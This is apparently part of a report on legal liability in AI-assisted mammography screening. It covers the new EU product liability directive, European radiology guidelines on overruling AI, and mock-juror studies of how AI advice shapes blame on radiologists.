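A woman may also be able to claim against the company that made the software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under this kind of law, the claimant must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software and AI systems among the products the directive covers, and DataGuidance's *EU* adds that the developer of an AI system should count as its manufacturer.

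The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Much of the software that European programmes now use went on the market earlier, so it stays under the previous rules, at least until a major update. EU countries also have to put the directive into effect through national law.

It is hard for a patient to prove that a complex AI system was defective, but Global Law Experts reports that the directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, unless the maker can disprove it. A missed cancer is weak evidence of a defect, since every system misses some. The patient would have a better case if an update had made the software worse, or if it performed below the maker's stated accuracy on the clinic's type of machine. If the hospital had chosen the threshold,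 the maker could argue that a lower one would have flagged her exam.

The directive may therefore help in the first and third cases, where the software gave the cancer a low score. It offers little help in the second, because the software flagged the cancer. The woman's claim in that case would be against the radiologists who dismissed the flag, or the hospital they work for.

### What the guidelines recommend

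Guidelines help courts decide what a competent radiologist would have done, though they are not law. The European Commission suggests that programmes not use single reading with AI. Taken literally, this conflicts with the single reading of low-scoring exams in Denmark and Malmö. It also conflicts with Sankt Göran's arrangement unless the AI counts as a second reader. The suggestion rests on very weak evidence, so a programme with good results of its own could reasonably depart from it.

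The European Society of Breast Imaging is more open to replacing a reader with AI. In the society's recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues write that radiologists may accept or overrule AI findings "without need for explanation in the report", because nobody has shown that AI improves long-term outcomes. MASAI's interval cancer results, published later, did not establish an improvement, so this reason largely still holds. Schiaffino and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, though they accept its use during the reading. The Córdoba trial, which included tomosynthesis, was published after their recommendations.

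The freedom to overrule AI partly protects radiologists who dismiss a flag, since it shows that their profession did not regard the flag as binding. The advice about explanations helps them less, because leaving out the reason saves a few seconds but leaves no evidence that anyone considered the marked area. A short menu of reasons, like the categories in Aberdeen, would preserve that evidence with little extra work.

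The society's view of AI as an optional aid also fits some uses of AI better than others. A radiologist can ignore a mark, but can't ignore a score that has already determined whether a colleague will read the exam, or overrule the result of an exam that never reaches the worklist. For those decisions, it matters more that the society also wants any programme introducing AI to monitor its recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates, which is the programme's job rather than the individual reader's.

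### How mock jurors judged radiologists who missed what AI found

Few lawsuits have involved medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. The best-known experiment on radiologists is by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people read about two radiologists who were being sued. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

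The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In the other four, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates. The table gives the published results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
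| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that was right hurt the radiologist's defence much more than an AI that made the same mistake helped it, which was only a little. This suggests that a jury would judge the consensus radiologists who dismissed a correct flag more harshly than the radiologist who agreed with a low score, even if they had all looked equally carefully.

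The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Knowing it reminded participants that AI makes mistakes too, and Bernstein says people who know this have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI. In breast screening, the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms would be more useful to the defence. If courts are going to see such figures, hospitals need to collect them for their own software and threshold.

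Fear of blame could also change how radiologists read. If they protected themselves by recalling every woman with an AI flag, the consensus discussion would no longer filter out false alarms. In the Stockholm trial, the radiologists dismissed 1,800 AI-only flags and recalled about 1,700 women in total, so recalling everyone with such a flag would have roughly doubled the number of recalls. European radiologists show no sign of doing this now, and the low share of AI-only flags they act on suggests they are not.

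### Reading first as a defence

Bernstein's team tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI result affects how people blame the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the same missed brain bleed. In every version, AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

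This favours delayed prompts, extra readings and consensus discussions, where a radiologist has already recorded a first judgement. Concurrent support looks worst, because there is no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice.

However, a workflow that looks more careful to jurors isn't necessarily safer for patients. In the Milan experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists almost no protection when that advice was wrong. This doesn't contradict Bernstein's result, because the radiologist in that study had rejected correct advice. But a hospital that chooses the order of reading for legal reasons shouldn't assume that accuracy will also improve.

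AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading the mammogram twice would protect a radiologist from blame when the AI misses the abnormality too and gives the woman a low score.

### From American juries to European courts

These percentages are weak evidence of how a European case would be decided. In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In Sweden and Denmark, patients usually seek compensation from schemes that don't require them to prove that a particular doctor was at fault.

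Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by giving the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They took the case from an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). A patient with ovarian cancer deteriorated after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given her either the standard dose or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected the advice of the hospital's AI system. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

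| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The German physicians were the most lenient. Averaged over all the versions, they rated the doctor's decision about two-thirds of a point higher than the Americans did. But the AI's advice influenced them too. They rated the decision to give the unusual dose 0.76 points lower if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the difference was only 0.24 points and could be due to chance.

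Dismissing an AI-only flag at consensus probably resembles the second situation more than the first. Radiologists dismiss most such flags, so a court-appointed expert would probably see the decision as ordinary practice. That could change if acting on certain flags became standard, for instance through a rule like MASAI's recall instruction for the riskiest exams. A radiologist who then dismissed such a flag would depart from both the AI and normal care, the combination the German physicians judged most harshly.

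The comparison is loose because choosing a dose is very different from interpreting a faint shadow on an image. The physicians also came from four university hospitals, and few of them may have had the experience of a typical court expert. Bernstein's cases are closer in subject but involve a single radiologist, whereas in Stockholm two people usually share the decision to dismiss a flag. His stroke patient had symptoms that made bleeding a real possibility, while a woman at screening has no symptoms and is very unlikely to have cancer.

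In all these experiments, people also knew that the patient had come to harm. A court expert who looks at an old mammogram with the cancer already marked also judges with hindsight, and a faint sign is much easier to see once you know where it is. A fairer test would mix the woman's exam with ordinary ones and ask several radiologists to read them under the original conditions. If her exam had a low AI score and a single reader, they would see that score and read alone. If the AI had flagged her exam, they would see its mark among the many false ones that the consensus radiologists had to assess.
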